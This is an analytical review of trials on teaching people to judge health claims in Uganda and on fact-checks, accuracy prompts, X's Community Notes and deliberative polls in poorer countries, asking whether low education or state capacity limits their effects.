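Nsangi and colleagues found that the course helped children at every level of reading skill, but helped better readers more.

Good readers gained more than poor readers, both in points and in the share of errors they eliminated. As an invented example, suppose poor readers would score 41% without the course and good readers 47%, and the course adds 15 points for poor readers and 25 for good ones. The gap grows from 6 points to 16. Poor readers eliminate 15 of their 59 errors, about a quarter, while good readers eliminate 25 of their 53, nearly half. The two measures can rank the groups differently when the weaker group gains more points, but not when the stronger group does, because the stronger group has fewer errors to begin with.

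The spread of the actual scores also suggests a wider gap. If every child had gained the same number of points, the standard deviation would have been the same in both groups of schools, but it was 15.2 points without the course and 18.8 with it. Some of that difference could arise because some schools taught the lessons well and others badly.

It is unclear how much of the difference is due to reading itself, because good readers may also attend more often or get more help at home. Reading ability may also have affected test scores directly. A child who understood the lesson but misread the question would lose the mark, so the test would understate what she learned from the course.

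The overall gain was too large to have come only from good readers. According to the World Bank's *Uganda Learning Poverty Brief 2021* (2021), 83% of Ugandan children of late primary age are not proficient in reading. If the trial schools were typical and only the proficient 17% had benefited, the pass rate could have risen by at most 17 points, yet it rose by 42 even before the adjustment. The trial schools may have been better than typical, because the researchers left out schools that took too long to reach. But even if they had twice the national share of proficient readers, those readers alone could have raised the pass rate by at most 34 points. The World Bank set a high bar for proficiency, so many of the other children who benefited could presumably read a simple text. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that children must read proficiently to benefit, but not against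 the idea that they need basic literacy.

### A year later, and the parents

The researchers tested a separate programme on the children's parents. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up of a trial in which 675 parents heard either a podcast about judging treatment claims or ordinary health announcements. Research assistants brought the recordings to the parents' homes and workplaces over seven to ten weeks. The article also reports the children's results after a year.

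| Share who passed | Soon after, without → with the programme | One year later, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Children, primary school course | 27% → 69% | 52% → 80% |
| Parents, podcast | 38% → 71% | 40% → 47% |

The children kept what they had learned. Those who had not taken the course also improved over the year, so the adjusted effect on the pass rate fell from 50 percentage points to 40, which is still very large. A third of the children did not take the second test. If they were mostly weaker pupils, their absence would explain some of the rise in both groups.

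Most of the parents' gain disappeared. Semakula and colleagues point out that the podcast took about an hour and a half in all, compared with about 12 hours of lessons, and that parents listened alone and had no exercises. They add that adults have held their misconceptions for longer. We cannot tell from the trials how much each of these mattered, but the contrast fits the evidence from Bihar that an hour or so of teaching is too little.

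Nearly half of the parents had been only to primary school. Soon after the podcast, the researchers detected no difference in its effect between parents with primary, secondary and tertiary education. Parents did not need to read, because they could listen in Luganda, a local language, and an interviewer gave them the test with recorded questions. That might explain the result, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that good readers gain more only when a programme requires reading. A year later, the podcast's effect did differ by education. It was largest for parents with tertiary education, smallest for those with secondary education, and in between for those with primary education. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, which is hard to explain and may well be chance.

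### From printed books to a teacher's phone

The primary school course spread less than its results would suggest, and Ssenyonga and colleagues name the cost of the printed materials as a major barrier. The trial's protocol, *Does the use of the Informed Healthcare Choices (IHC) primary school resources*, called for a textbook for every pupil. The 60 schools that taught the course therefore needed more than 6,000 textbooks, plus exercise books, and each additional pupil adds to the cost.

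For secondary schools, the project therefore put the lesson plans online. Teachers open them on a smartphone and teach with a blackboard, or a projector if there is one, and pupils need no materials of their own. Ssenyonga and colleagues accept that this may make the lessons less effective. Three trials tested this version, which has ten 40-minute lessons, with 11,344 pupils at 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024) pooled the results in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*. Soon after the lessons, 58% of pupils who had taken them passed the test, compared with 26% of the others. The adjusted effect was 33 percentage points then and 26 a year later, although 27% of the pupils missed the second test.

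Many teachers needed the lessons too. In Uganda, only 25 of the 40 biology teachers in schools without the course passed the test, compared with 38 of the 40 who taught it.

In the pooled trials, earlier exam marks show roughly the same pattern as reading did in the primary schools. Soon after the course, it had raised the odds of passing 1.57 times as much for pupils with moderate or high marks in earlier school exams as for those with low marks. A year later the ratio was 1.22, which could be due to chance. The course also helped boys more than girls both times. It helped more in smaller classes too, though the evidence on class size was convincing only after a year. The researchers had not originally hypothesized the sex difference, and they rate their confidence in it as moderate.

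Some pupils reported harms from the course when Chesire and colleagues asked them a year later. About 18% had found the lessons stressful, and 26% reported some other bad effect or disadvantage. Most said that they had used the lessons to challenge their teachers, parents or friends, and between 14% and 20% described doing so as a bad experience. Almost half of the teachers had at least sometimes seen pupils rely on the false claims that the lessons used as examples. Nobody asked pupils who had not taken the course the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the stress came from school in general. The podcast trial recorded no adverse effects, but after a year its listeners were 13 points less willing than other parents to take part in medical research, and somewhat less likely to have thought about the basis of the last claim they had heard.

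Evidence about everyday use is mixed. Ten pupils from each secondary school described a health claim they had come across in the past week. Among those who correctly identified the claim's basis, 62% of pupils who had taken the course judged its reliability correctly, compared with 42% of the others. But the two groups gave broadly similar reasons for deciding whether to act on the claim, and most relied on personal experience.

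### How a real difference can go unnoticed

In Bihar, pupils who knew more science at the start did not consistently gain more from the course. This may not contradict the Ugandan result, because tests that compare subgroups often miss real differences.

The podcast trial, for example, detected no difference in benefit between more and less educated parents, but it could have missed a difference large enough to matter a great deal. When the parents first took the test, 289 of them had only primary education and 115 had tertiary education. Given how widely scores varied, the estimated difference between the podcast's effects on these two groups has a standard error of about 4 points. The podcast raised scores by 15.5 points on average. If it had raised the better educated group's scores by 8 points more than the other group's, about half the average effect, the trial would have had only about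 an even chance of detecting the difference.

Even in large trials, an effect can be statistically significant at one measurement and not at the next without any real change. In the secondary schools, the course appeared to work better with a projector than with a blackboard. The odds of passing rose 1.71 times as much with a projector soon after the course, and 1.79 times as much a year later. Only the first result was statistically significant, because the second estimate was much less precise. A reader who looked only at significance would think the advantage had disappeared, although the estimate had risen slightly.

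Bihar's trial was far larger, so its main problem was probably the narrow range of skill among its pupils rather than a shortage of people. If the spread of skill in a sample is half as wide, researchers need four times as many people to estimate equally well how an effect changes with skill. The Ugandan course was taught to school classes, with whatever mix of readers they contained.

Crude measurement hides differences too. The secondary school trials graded pupils' English from four questions, and a measure that short will put some good readers among the poor ones and the reverse, which makes the two groups look more similar than they are. (Testing many subgroups causes the opposite error, since one comparison in twenty will look significant by luck.)

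Both results could also be right. Reading may matter more for a course built around a textbook than for one built around conversation and role play, and science knowledge is a different skill from reading.

### From pupils to whole societies

Suppose that good readers really do learn more from these lessons. It is tempting to infer that societies with more good readers will too, but the inference does not follow. A simple model separates the two claims:

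gain = a + b × (pupil's skill − average skill in her society) + c × (average skill in her society)

Here *a* is a constant, *b* is the advantage of being more skilled than others in one's country, and *c* is the advantage of living in a more skilled society. A trial in one country can estimate *b*, but someone choosing between countries needs to know *c*, which may be larger or smaller than *b*, or have the opposite sign.

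Poor reading might hold back a whole country less than it holds back a pupil within one, because people write lessons for a typical pupil. The project tried out its materials in Ugandan schools before the trial, so a poor reader there got a book written for children who read better than she did. Her disadvantage comes partly from being behind her classmates. In a country where most children read as she does, the same team would presumably have written a simpler book.

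On the other hand, *c* might be larger than *b*, because a weak reader in a good school still has a capable teacher and classmates who can explain things. In a society where skills are low everywhere, she may have neither. Baseline capacity also includes newspapers, ministries and courts, which are nearly the same for two pupils in the same classroom, so comparing them can't show how much such institutions matter.

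The secondary school trials allow a rough check, because they ran the same course in three countries. Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention on the ability*, report that after a year 32% of Kenyan pupils passed without the course and 53% with it. The Ugandan figures, in *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention*, are almost the same, at 33% and 53%. Subtracting both countries' results from the pooled totals gives about 20% and 50% for Rwanda. The course therefore raised the pass rate by about 30 points in Rwanda, where untaught pupils did worst, and by about 20 points in the other two countries. It also removed a larger share of failures in Rwanda, nearly two fifths compared with about three tenths.

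Three countries are too few to establish a trend. All the Rwandan schools used a projector, which may have helped. Low scores on this test also do not mean that Rwanda's schools are badly run. Still, pupils with low exam marks gained less, and if the same pattern held across countries, Rwanda would have gained least.

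## Do fact-checks, prompts and user-written notes work in every country?

The courses in Bihar and Uganda took hours, and somebody had to find and train the teachers. A fact-check, which explains why a particular claim is false, takes a minute or two to read, and the reader only has to understand and believe it. Other methods require even less of people. An accuracy prompt is a question or reminder that makes people think about whether news is true before they share it. On the social network X, users write short notes that appear beneath misleading posts. If low capacity is a problem mainly because people lack the skills to learn from an intervention, these methods should avoid this problem, since there is so little to learn.

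### Twenty-two fact-checks in four countries

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks, two of them in all four countries. On average, a fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* reports that most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claim without a correction raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. (A correction can do more than undo that damage, presumably because many people half believed the claim before the experiment began.)

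Porter and Wood found that the effects of fact-checks varied little between the countries they studied. If fact-checks worked only on a well-prepared public, their effects should have differed more between Nigeria and the United Kingdom, which have very different schooling, media and government.

The comparison between countries is imprecise, however, because only two of the 22 fact-checks ran in every country. A claim that most Nigerians have barely heard of may be easier to correct than one that Britons have argued about for years. Differences between the claims could therefore hide differences in how people in each country respond to fact-checks.

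The experiments also measured belief in the same claim that the fact-check had just corrected. Someone who reads that a cure is fake can report afterwards that it is fake without having become any better at judging cures. Fact-checks probably work well across countries because they give readers the answer, whereas a list of tips gives them a method and leaves them to find the answer themselves. But somebody has to write a new fact-check for each new falsehood.

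These experiments took place where fact-checkers were already working. Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021) describes how three fact-checking organisations, Full Fact in Britain, Africa Check and Chequeado in Argentina, set up the study with the two academics. The organisations had an interest in the result, but they decided beforehand to write it up whatever it was. For *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, an experiment from 2021, researchers also looked for places with fact-checking organisations, so that they could show participants credible corrections. Such experiments therefore leave out countries with no fact-checkers, where capacity is most likely to be the obstacle.

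### Why a reminder helps more in richer countries

Accuracy prompts have been tested more widely. For *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues recruited 34,286 social media users in early 2021, with at least 1,900 in each country. The countries ranged from the United States and Australia to India, Nigeria, Egypt and the Philippines. Everyone saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19, drawn from one international set, so the content did not vary by country, unlike in the fact-checking study.

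Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first group rated how accurate the headlines were. The second said how likely they would be to share each one. The third rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline (the prompt) before answering the same question about sharing. The fourth read four of Facebook's tips before answering that question.

In every country, people distinguished less between true and false headlines when they said what they would share than when they said what they believed. The prompt narrowed this gap. It increased the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones, called sharing discernment, by 0.171 on average, compared with 0.076 for the tips.

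The prompt's effect varied a good deal between countries, and was larger in those that were richer, less corrupt and more politically open. Arechar and colleagues' explanation is that a reminder to care about accuracy gives people no reason to avoid sharing a false headline they believe. People in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as people in the United Kingdom did, while belief in the true ones differed little.

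The researchers support this explanation by showing that the prompt tended to work better in countries where the gap between judging and sharing was wider, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 16 countries. That correlation probably overstates the support for the explanation, because both measures depend on the same sharing group. The researchers calculated the gap by subtracting that group's discernment from that of the group who judged accuracy, and the prompt's effect by subtracting it from that of the prompted group. If a country's sharing group did badly by chance, both numbers would rise. The link with national wealth does not have this problem, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of 16 countries, in which wealth, openness and low corruption tend to go together.

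Even so, the accuracy prompt is the clearest case so far of a light intervention that works better where capacity is already higher. Arechar and colleagues could also separate differences between people in the same country from differences between countries, which the Ugandan trials could not do. They found little sign that any kind of person within a country gained more from the prompt, including people with more education, but the differences between countries were large. A researcher who had tested the prompt in only one country would have concluded that skill made no difference to its effect, and would have been wrong about what to expect elsewhere.

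### A second look at the tips

Arechar and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of the tips in this experiment differed between countries. They found no significant variation (p = 0.49), nor any link with wealth, freedom or corruption. This corrects Democratic Erosion's review, which describes the tips as working in some rich countries and not in the poorer ones. As with the two Indian samples in the original tips trial, a significant result in one sample but not in another does not establish that the effect differs between them.

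The tips may still work better in some countries than in others. Each country had only about 540 people in each group and the effect was small, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between countries. It also measured what people said they would share, not what they believed. But it gives no good reason to think that tips fail among people in poorer countries who are already online.

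The interventions can do more good in some places than in others, even if they work through similar psychological mechanisms. The same mechanism produced a large benefit where people could already judge the headlines and a small one where they could not. Guess, who led the original tips trial, told Schoenberger that the 16-country study conclusively shows similar mechanisms at work around the world, and that may well be right.

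### Who never got into the surveys

Of the 54,757 people who began the 16-country survey, the researchers turned away 20,216, or 37%, because they had no social media account or failed a simple attention test. These rules make sense for a study of social media, but they also exclude people whom a reminder or a list of tips might not help. In every country, the remaining participants who passed more attention checks were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

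The remaining participants were much better educated than the general population in some countries. Arechar and colleagues found it reassuring that education did not alter the effects, but the reassurance is limited because everyone in the sample was online and could complete a written questionnaire. The range of skill was narrow, as it was among Bihar's pupils.

Ronzani (2025), in *Towards the study of world misinformation*, lists other groups that online research misses, including refugees, people in war zones and the very poor, who have little attention to spare for checking a rumour. He thinks these people might benefit most from help because they have fewer tools. If so, light interventions would substitute for capacity, but this is only a reasonable guess. When Guess and colleagues sought out such people in Uttar Pradesh, the tips did not help them. Nobody has shown that a fact-check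 would help them more, though it might, particularly if someone read it aloud.

### Warning people in advance

In *Interventions to Counter Misinformation*, Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) reviewed 176 tests of interventions from 155 randomised studies. They conclude that debunking (which includes fact-checks) and prebunking (warning people before they meet a false claim) are generally effective in both richer and poorer countries. They found more mixed results for media literacy teaching.

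Only nine of the 56 debunking studies in the review, and seven of the 25 prebunking studies, took place in poorer countries. Blair and colleagues read the studies and judged the weight of the evidence, giving more credit to the rigorous ones, rather than pooling the results statistically.

Studies from poorer countries are newer on average, and more of them are still unpublished. Since journals prefer positive results, the published record from richer countries probably lacks many of its own failures. Part of the apparent gap between rich and poor countries may therefore come from these missing results.

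The most discouraging results for prebunking come from India. *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* (Harjani, Basol and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial, held in rural India, of a game meant to train players to recognise misinformation. According to Ronzani's summary, the game did not significantly reduce players' belief in misinformation or their willingness to share it. Two suggested reasons, he reports, are that the players had little experience of games on a screen and that the idea of inoculation relies on metaphors that may be unfamiliar there. Only about one household in four in regions like these is digitally literate.

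Both reasons would attribute the failure to fit or capacity. A simpler possibility is that such games do little anywhere. Blair and colleagues report that they may be less effective than researchers first thought in richer countries too, and cite a reanalysis which found that players had become more distrustful of all news. Seabrooke and colleagues' null result for an earlier game is consistent with this. If the game does little for anyone, we could learn nothing about rural India from its failure there.

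*Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* describes a larger effort to tailor material to its audience. Researchers made five funny videos starring a well-known Indian influencer, each about a trick common on Indian social media, such as scapegoating or taking material out of context. They tested the videos in a pilot study, two field studies and a study on YouTube with 129,710 people. Some results were significant, but viewers did not consistently get better at recognising the tricks. Many of these people were watching YouTube, so they must already have been familiar with screens.

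The failures may differ from the successes in teaching people a technique instead of giving them an answer. Prebunking can warn about one false claim, which makes it little more than an early fact-check, or it can explain a trick and leave people to spot it themselves. Both of the Indian interventions took the second approach, which Blair and colleagues say has mixed evidence even in richer countries. So the techniques seem hard to teach briefly anywhere, and poor schooling may have made this harder without being the main cause. The four-month course in Bihar fits this explanation, since it also taught techniques but spent far more time on them.

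### Somebody has to write the fact-check

If giving people answers works across countries but teaching them techniques does not, it matters how many answers fact-checkers can supply. There were 44 fact-checking projects in the world in 2014. By 2021 there were 391, in 105 countries, according to a count cited in *Combatting rumors around the French election*. *We Follow the Disinformation* gives a more recent count of 417 organisations in more than a hundred countries. That averages about four per country, and a country may have dozens of languages and thousands of rumours. Arechar and colleagues describe the share of online content that professionals can check as minuscule, especially in countries without a robust press.

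Some governments make fact-checking harder. Blair and colleagues note that Alt News, an Indian fact-checking organisation, came under intense government scrutiny after it tried to debunk rumours about child kidnappers and about Muslims spreading COVID-19. Seward, Wasserman and colleagues report in *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* that authorities in Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used vague laws against "fake news" to silence journalists and activists. In Porter and Wood's four-country study, Nigerians responded to fact-checks about as well as people in the other countries, so the weakness in Nigeria may lie in producing the checks.

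Language is another constraint. Seward and colleagues write that foreign platforms dominate Africa's advertising markets but invest little in moderating content in local languages. Automated systems miss local idiom, and platforms lack the capacity to detect harmful posts in many indigenous languages. A false claim in one of these languages may circulate without any professional seeing it.

A fact-check also has to reach the people who believed the claim. Most trials skip this step because the researchers show the fact-check to participants directly. Suppose a fact-check lowers belief by 0.59 points among its readers, but only one person in fifty reads it. The average fall across the population is about 0.01 points, which is too small for a survey to detect. Fact-checkers depend on broadcasters and platforms to reach everyone else, but Seward and colleagues report that by 2025 the platforms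 were rolling back many of their measures, which had included partnerships with fact-checkers.

This may explain an odd result in the review by Blair and colleagues, which asked 138 experts to divide imaginary money among interventions for poorer countries. The experts had the most confidence in media literacy, training for journalists and changes to platforms, which have had few trials. They were least hopeful about methods such as fact-checks and prompts, which have the best record. The experts could be wrong, or they may be considering the costs of getting a correction to a remote district, which survey experiments leave out.

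One trial partly addressed delivery. Bowles and colleagues sent fact-checks to people in South Africa over WhatsApp for six months, as text messages or podcasts. The recipients became better at spotting false claims that they had not already seen corrected. This goes beyond what Porter and Wood measured, and it suggests that people who regularly receive fact-checks may eventually learn some of the method behind them. Ronzani counts the trial among the promising results from poorer countries. He also describes research on WhatsApp in which people responded more to spoken corrections than to written ones, and more readily passed on corrections from close contacts. Audio also has an advantage where many people read poorly.

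The participants had agreed to receive the messages, though, and the trial relied on Africa Check to produce the material. It therefore shows that people in a middle-income country can benefit from a fact-checking service over time. A country without such a service would have to build one first.

### Using a crowd in place of professionals

Ordinary people could make up for the shortage of professionals if their judgments were good enough, and Arechar and colleagues found that their averaged judgments often were. In almost every country, the average of 15 ratings per headline scored a true headline above a false one more than 90% of the time. With 10 ratings, this happened more than 80% of the time in every country, including India, where individual raters did worst.

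Averaging the ratings of people who are individually poor judges can produce good judgments, as an invented example shows. Suppose people rate accuracy from 0 to 1, true headlines get 0.15 more than false ones on average, and the ratings of any one headline have a standard deviation of 0.3. If one person rates a true headline and another rates a false one, the true headline gets the higher rating about 64% of the time. Averaging 15 ratings for each headline divides the standard deviation by √15, or nearly 4, so the true headline gets the higher average about 91% of the time.

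This works only if the raters' mistakes are independent. When most people in a country share a false belief, perhaps because the only television channel has repeated it, adding raters only makes the crowd more confident in its error. The headlines in the experiment were also clear-cut and concerned a worldwide pandemic. Questions about a local election would be a harder test. On a real platform, people also choose what to rate, so a political group can target an accurate post and mark it false.

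### How Community Notes chooses what to publish

X's system, Community Notes, deals with that last problem in an unusual way. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The public sees a note only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system does not ask the volunteers about their politics. An algorithm compares everyone's past ratings and gives each rater a position on a scale, so that people who have tended to like the same notes end up close together. It then splits the ratings of each note into parts:

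rating ≈ rater's generosity + note's shared helpfulness + (rater's position × note's lean)

The algorithm adjusts for generosity, because some raters call nearly everything helpful, and for lean, which is how much more one side likes the note than the other does. It then scores the note on the shared helpfulness that remains, and the note appears only if that score is high.

For example, suppose that 100 people, all equally generous raters, have rated two notes. Eighty belong to group A, at position +1, and 20 belong to group B, at position −1.

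| | Group A finds it helpful | Group B finds it helpful | All 100 raters | Shared helpfulness | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 100% | 20% | 84% | 60% | +40 |
| Note Q | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Note P would win a simple vote, by 84 to 80. But its score is 60 + 40 in group A and 60 − 40 in group B, so much of its support comes from its lean. If a note needs a shared score of 70%, only Note Q appears. Group A could grow to ten times its size and call Note P helpful every time, and the shared score would stay where it is. (The real algorithm has to estimate the positions and leans together, from ratings with many gaps, and it applies further checks.)

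The method guards well against a majority that wants to use notes to attack its opponents. However, it measures agreement rather than truth. Note P might be accurate, and group B might dislike it for exactly that reason. Most notes volunteers propose never reach the public, and where a society's camps agree on very little, accurate notes on the questions that divide them will rarely be published.

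The algorithm also needs enough people to rate each note, including people from both sides of a dispute. This gives languages with many users on X a great advantage. In a language with a few dozen active volunteers, most of them students in the capital, good notes may wait for ratings until the false post has stopped circulating. The algorithm finds the division that best explains past ratings, which may not be the one that matters for a particular rumour. If raters are divided over economics but nearly all belong to the same religion, they may agree on a note that slanders another religion.

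In many poorer countries, people also rely more on WhatsApp, where messages are private, as Blair and colleagues point out. User-written notes cannot reach rumours that spread there because there is no public post to attach a note to.

### Notes after the professionals leave

These limits became more important in January 2025, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. Meta initially based the notes system on X's published algorithm. The fact-checking programme had paid professional fact-checkers, so the change affects their income as well as their reach.

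In July 2025, X began to let outside developers connect AI programs that draft notes, while human volunteers still rate the notes to decide which ones appear. This could help a good deal where volunteers are few, because a program can keep producing drafts in many languages. But if a language has too few raters for its existing notes, more drafts will help little and might even spread the ratings more thinly. The programs also need reliable sources to cite, which may be scarce in the same places.

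Notes depend on other institutions mainly for the sources they cite. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in notes on X in 2024. Users found notes with such links more credible, and these notes were more likely to win agreement from users with opposing views. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in stressing its own usefulness. These notes may also win more agreement because fact-checkers choose the plainest falsehoods, which both sides would recognise anyway. But whatever the exact ranking, a volunteer who writes that a figure is wrong has to link to the right one, which somebody had to produce.

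User-written notes therefore take over the editor's job of deciding which corrections deserve attention, and may do it better than a newspaper that half the country distrusts, but they still depend on the work of reporters and statistical offices. When a rumour is international, a volunteer in a country with a weak press can use work done abroad. If an old photograph from another war reappears as local news, the original is usually somewhere online, and the World Health Organization had already answered many of the COVID-19 myths in Arechar and colleagues' study. But if the rumour is that the district hospital has run out of insulin, neither a volunteer nor an AI program has anything to link to unless somebody nearby has gone to look.

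## Does public deliberation need educated citizens and a responsive state?

At a deliberative forum, citizens receive information about a public question and discuss it. They can contribute local knowledge that a fact-checker in the capital might never find. Patients, for example, usually know whether their district hospital has run out of insulin. But a forum is more demanding for citizens than a fact-check, because they have to follow arguments about unfamiliar policies and speak up in front of strangers, some of them richer or better educated. When researchers planned a forum on natural gas in Tanzania, policymakers there privately doubted that subsistence farmers could meaningfully discuss such a complex subject.

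Even if the farmers can deliberate well, discussion achieves little unless officials act on it. Public deliberation might therefore fail because citizens lack schooling or because the state doesn't respond, and the evidence on these two causes is very different.

### Deliberating without reading

The best evidence on schooling comes from deliberative polls, a method developed by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin. An advisory committee chooses policy options and prepares a balanced briefing. Interviewers survey a random sample of residents, who then spend two days alternating between small moderated groups and question sessions with experts. At the end, everyone answers the same survey questions again in private. The groups do not vote or try to agree, so nobody has to side publicly with a powerful neighbour.

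*Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes two polls in Bududa and Butaleja, rural districts of Uganda that often suffer floods and rock slides. The team picked households at random and then one person in each. Of the people interviewed, 201 of 210 in Bududa and 217 of 232 in Butaleja completed both days, helped by a payment of about $7 a day and the backing of local leaders. About two-thirds had no more than primary schooling, and 10% in Bududa and 8% in Butaleja had no schooling. Fishkin and colleagues do not say how many could not read, but they used video briefings and spoken interviews to include them. Men were overrepresented, making up 59% of one sample and 66% of the other.

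Another poll followed in January 2015 in Tamale, a fast-growing city in northern Ghana, and 208 residents completed it (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019, *Deliberation for Development*). Of these, 28% had never been to school and about a third could not read (Chen, 2020, *How deliberative designs empower citizens' voices*). The briefing was again a video, featuring a water seller and a car wash operator who recycled his water alongside professors and officials. Moderators spoke the local language and called participants "brother" and "sister".

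Opinions changed in all three places. In each Ugandan district, participants rated the importance of 36 policy options before and after, and about ten ratings changed by more than chance would easily explain. Chance alone would produce about two changes that large. The changes in Butaleja are more persuasive because some options lost support. The share of people who thought it important to send flood warnings by text message fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues think that participants had considered how unreliable the electricity and phone signal were. Support for having communities clear silt from the riverbeds also fell, from 55% to 42%, as people realised how much machinery the job would take. These reasons are sensible and depend more on knowing the district than on schooling.

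In Tamale, 39 of the 40 ratings went up. People may have learned why each proposal mattered, but a pleasant and flattering weekend may equally have made them favour everything on the list. Chirawurah and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments for the proposals were mostly stronger than those against. One question is more informative because it forced a choice. Many gardeners in Tamale water their vegetables with waste water from toilets, which produces more food but spreads cholera. On a scale where 10 was using only clean water, even if that meant growing fewer vegetables, the average answer rose from 9.0 to 9.5.

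Participants also learned some facts. Their average score on five multiple-choice questions rose from 25% to 38%. Chirawurah and colleagues' table shows that the improvement on one question, from 40% to 45%, could be due to chance, although they write that all five answers improved significantly.

Chen classified 422 remarks by hand from two of the 15 small groups in Tamale, and found that 90% of the 320 opinions came with a reason. Her standard was not very demanding, and would count a remark that backyard farming is important because a family can sell some of the produce. But more than a third of the reasoned opinions went further, for example by naming a condition that a proposal would need to succeed. One participant thought that backyard poultry would be profitable only if farming advisers came to show people how to keep the birds.

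Only 38 of the 422 remarks responded to somebody else, though nearly all of those had some substance. People seem to have offered reasons far more often than they answered one another's, even though exchanging arguments is supposed to be the point of deliberation. Chen has no comparison group of university graduates, which would help show whether they do any better.

### What two questionnaires cannot show

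None of these three polls compared participants with similar people who stayed at home. Chirawurah and colleagues reply that outside events were unlikely to have changed anyone's mind about such specific proposals over the period. That is fair, but other explanations are more worrying. People who have already answered a questionnaire may think about its questions afterwards, with or without a meeting. Guests who have received two days of hospitality may want to please their hosts. And if the event did change opinions, the video alone might have been enough, making the expensive part of the event unnecessary.

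The polls also leave open whether educated people dominated the discussions. Fishkin and colleagues checked how often each small group moved towards the view its better-educated members held at the start. This happened 24% of the time in Bududa and 42% in Butaleja, and Chirawurah and colleagues report 54% in Tamale. If the educated had imposed their views, these figures should have been much higher.

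This test can mislead, however. A video might persuade everyone that every proposal is important, raising all the ratings. If the educated members started with lower ratings than the rest, their groups' ratings would then move away from those starting ratings, however much influence the educated had. The test also does not show whether education predicted how much a person's own opinion changed, and neither article reports this.

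### The experiment in Tanzania

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, filled most of these gaps. After Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas, they interviewed 2,001 adults from 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods about what the country should do with it, then randomly assigned them to three groups. About 300 people watched a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various policies. Another 401 watched the video and were invited to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, with travel and lodging paid, and 370 of them went. The rest got neither. Interviewers phoned everyone some weeks later and reached 93%.

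The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to people in places where nobody saw the video.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and invitation to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about the gas | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Support for exporting it | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying it out as cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Preference for spending on social services | 0.03 | 0.13 |
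| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The video taught people something but did not detectably change any of their views on policy, while the deliberative poll changed several. (The paper's text describes the effect on social services as about 0.3, but its table gives 0.13.) Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, and not information, changed people's minds. The experiment does not quite show that, because participants in Dar es Salaam also spent much of two days questioning national experts, which gave them far more information than a half-hour film. A group that heard the experts but never met in small groups would have separated the effect of information from that of deliberation.

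A change of opinion is also not always an improvement. Economists mostly thought that Tanzania should export the gas, and participants moved towards that view. The International Monetary Fund's standard advice was to save much of the revenue, but participants still wanted to spend it. Someone who disagrees with the economists would judge these results differently. The rise in knowledge is easier to defend as an epistemic gain. It is about as large as the effect of Bihar's four-month course, though the test covered facts that the video had taught.

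The researchers did not separately test whether people with more schooling gained more, but they did test general knowledge and an estimate of wealth based partly on schooling. Neither made much difference. Participants who began one standard deviation (SD) higher in general knowledge learned only 0.02 SD more about the gas (standard error 0.05). The experiment would almost certainly have detected it if better informed people had learned 50% more than the average participant. The estimates for opinions are less precise. The largest gap was between men and women, with men moving 0.40 SD further towards supporting transparency.

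In Uganda's schools, by contrast, better readers learned more from lessons on judging health claims. The Tanzanians may have avoided this gap because they did not have to read anything. They could also ask an expert to explain, which a pupil in a class of 84 seldom can. If so, a well-run forum makes up for some of the skills its participants lack.

### Who speaks and who gets an answer

The important qualification is that the forum was well run. Sandefur and colleagues assigned participants and moderators to groups at random, so they could test whether moderators or particular participants swayed the rest of the group. A moderator's own views had almost no effect on what participants thought afterwards. The initial views of richer or better educated members had no detectable effect either, though a modest influence could have gone unnoticed.

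Other African forums have gone differently. An earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, also about oil money, found that discussion leaders largely determined the outcome. Fishkin and colleagues point out that those leaders could argue for their own opinions and that participants had chosen to attend. Bosancianu (2020) reports that discussion leaders also strongly influenced the results of citizens' meetings in Kampala, where men and native speakers of Luganda took part much more than others did. In Tanzania, the moderators were trained and supervised, and participants gave their final views privately. Those safeguards need an organisation that can provide them. Stanford researchers helped with the polls in Uganda, Ghana and Tanzania, and the American aid agency USAID paid for the first two. Much of the capacity to run these polls therefore came from abroad.

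India's village assemblies, called gram sabhas, operate without a random sample or outside moderators. The constitution requires them, as Parthasarathy and Rao explain in *Deliberative Democracy in India*, and villagers can use them to question officials about water, roads and benefits. In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Palaniswamy and Rao (2019) used software to analyse transcripts of assemblies in south India. They found that villagers challenged their officials and made specific requests, but women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant answer from state representatives.

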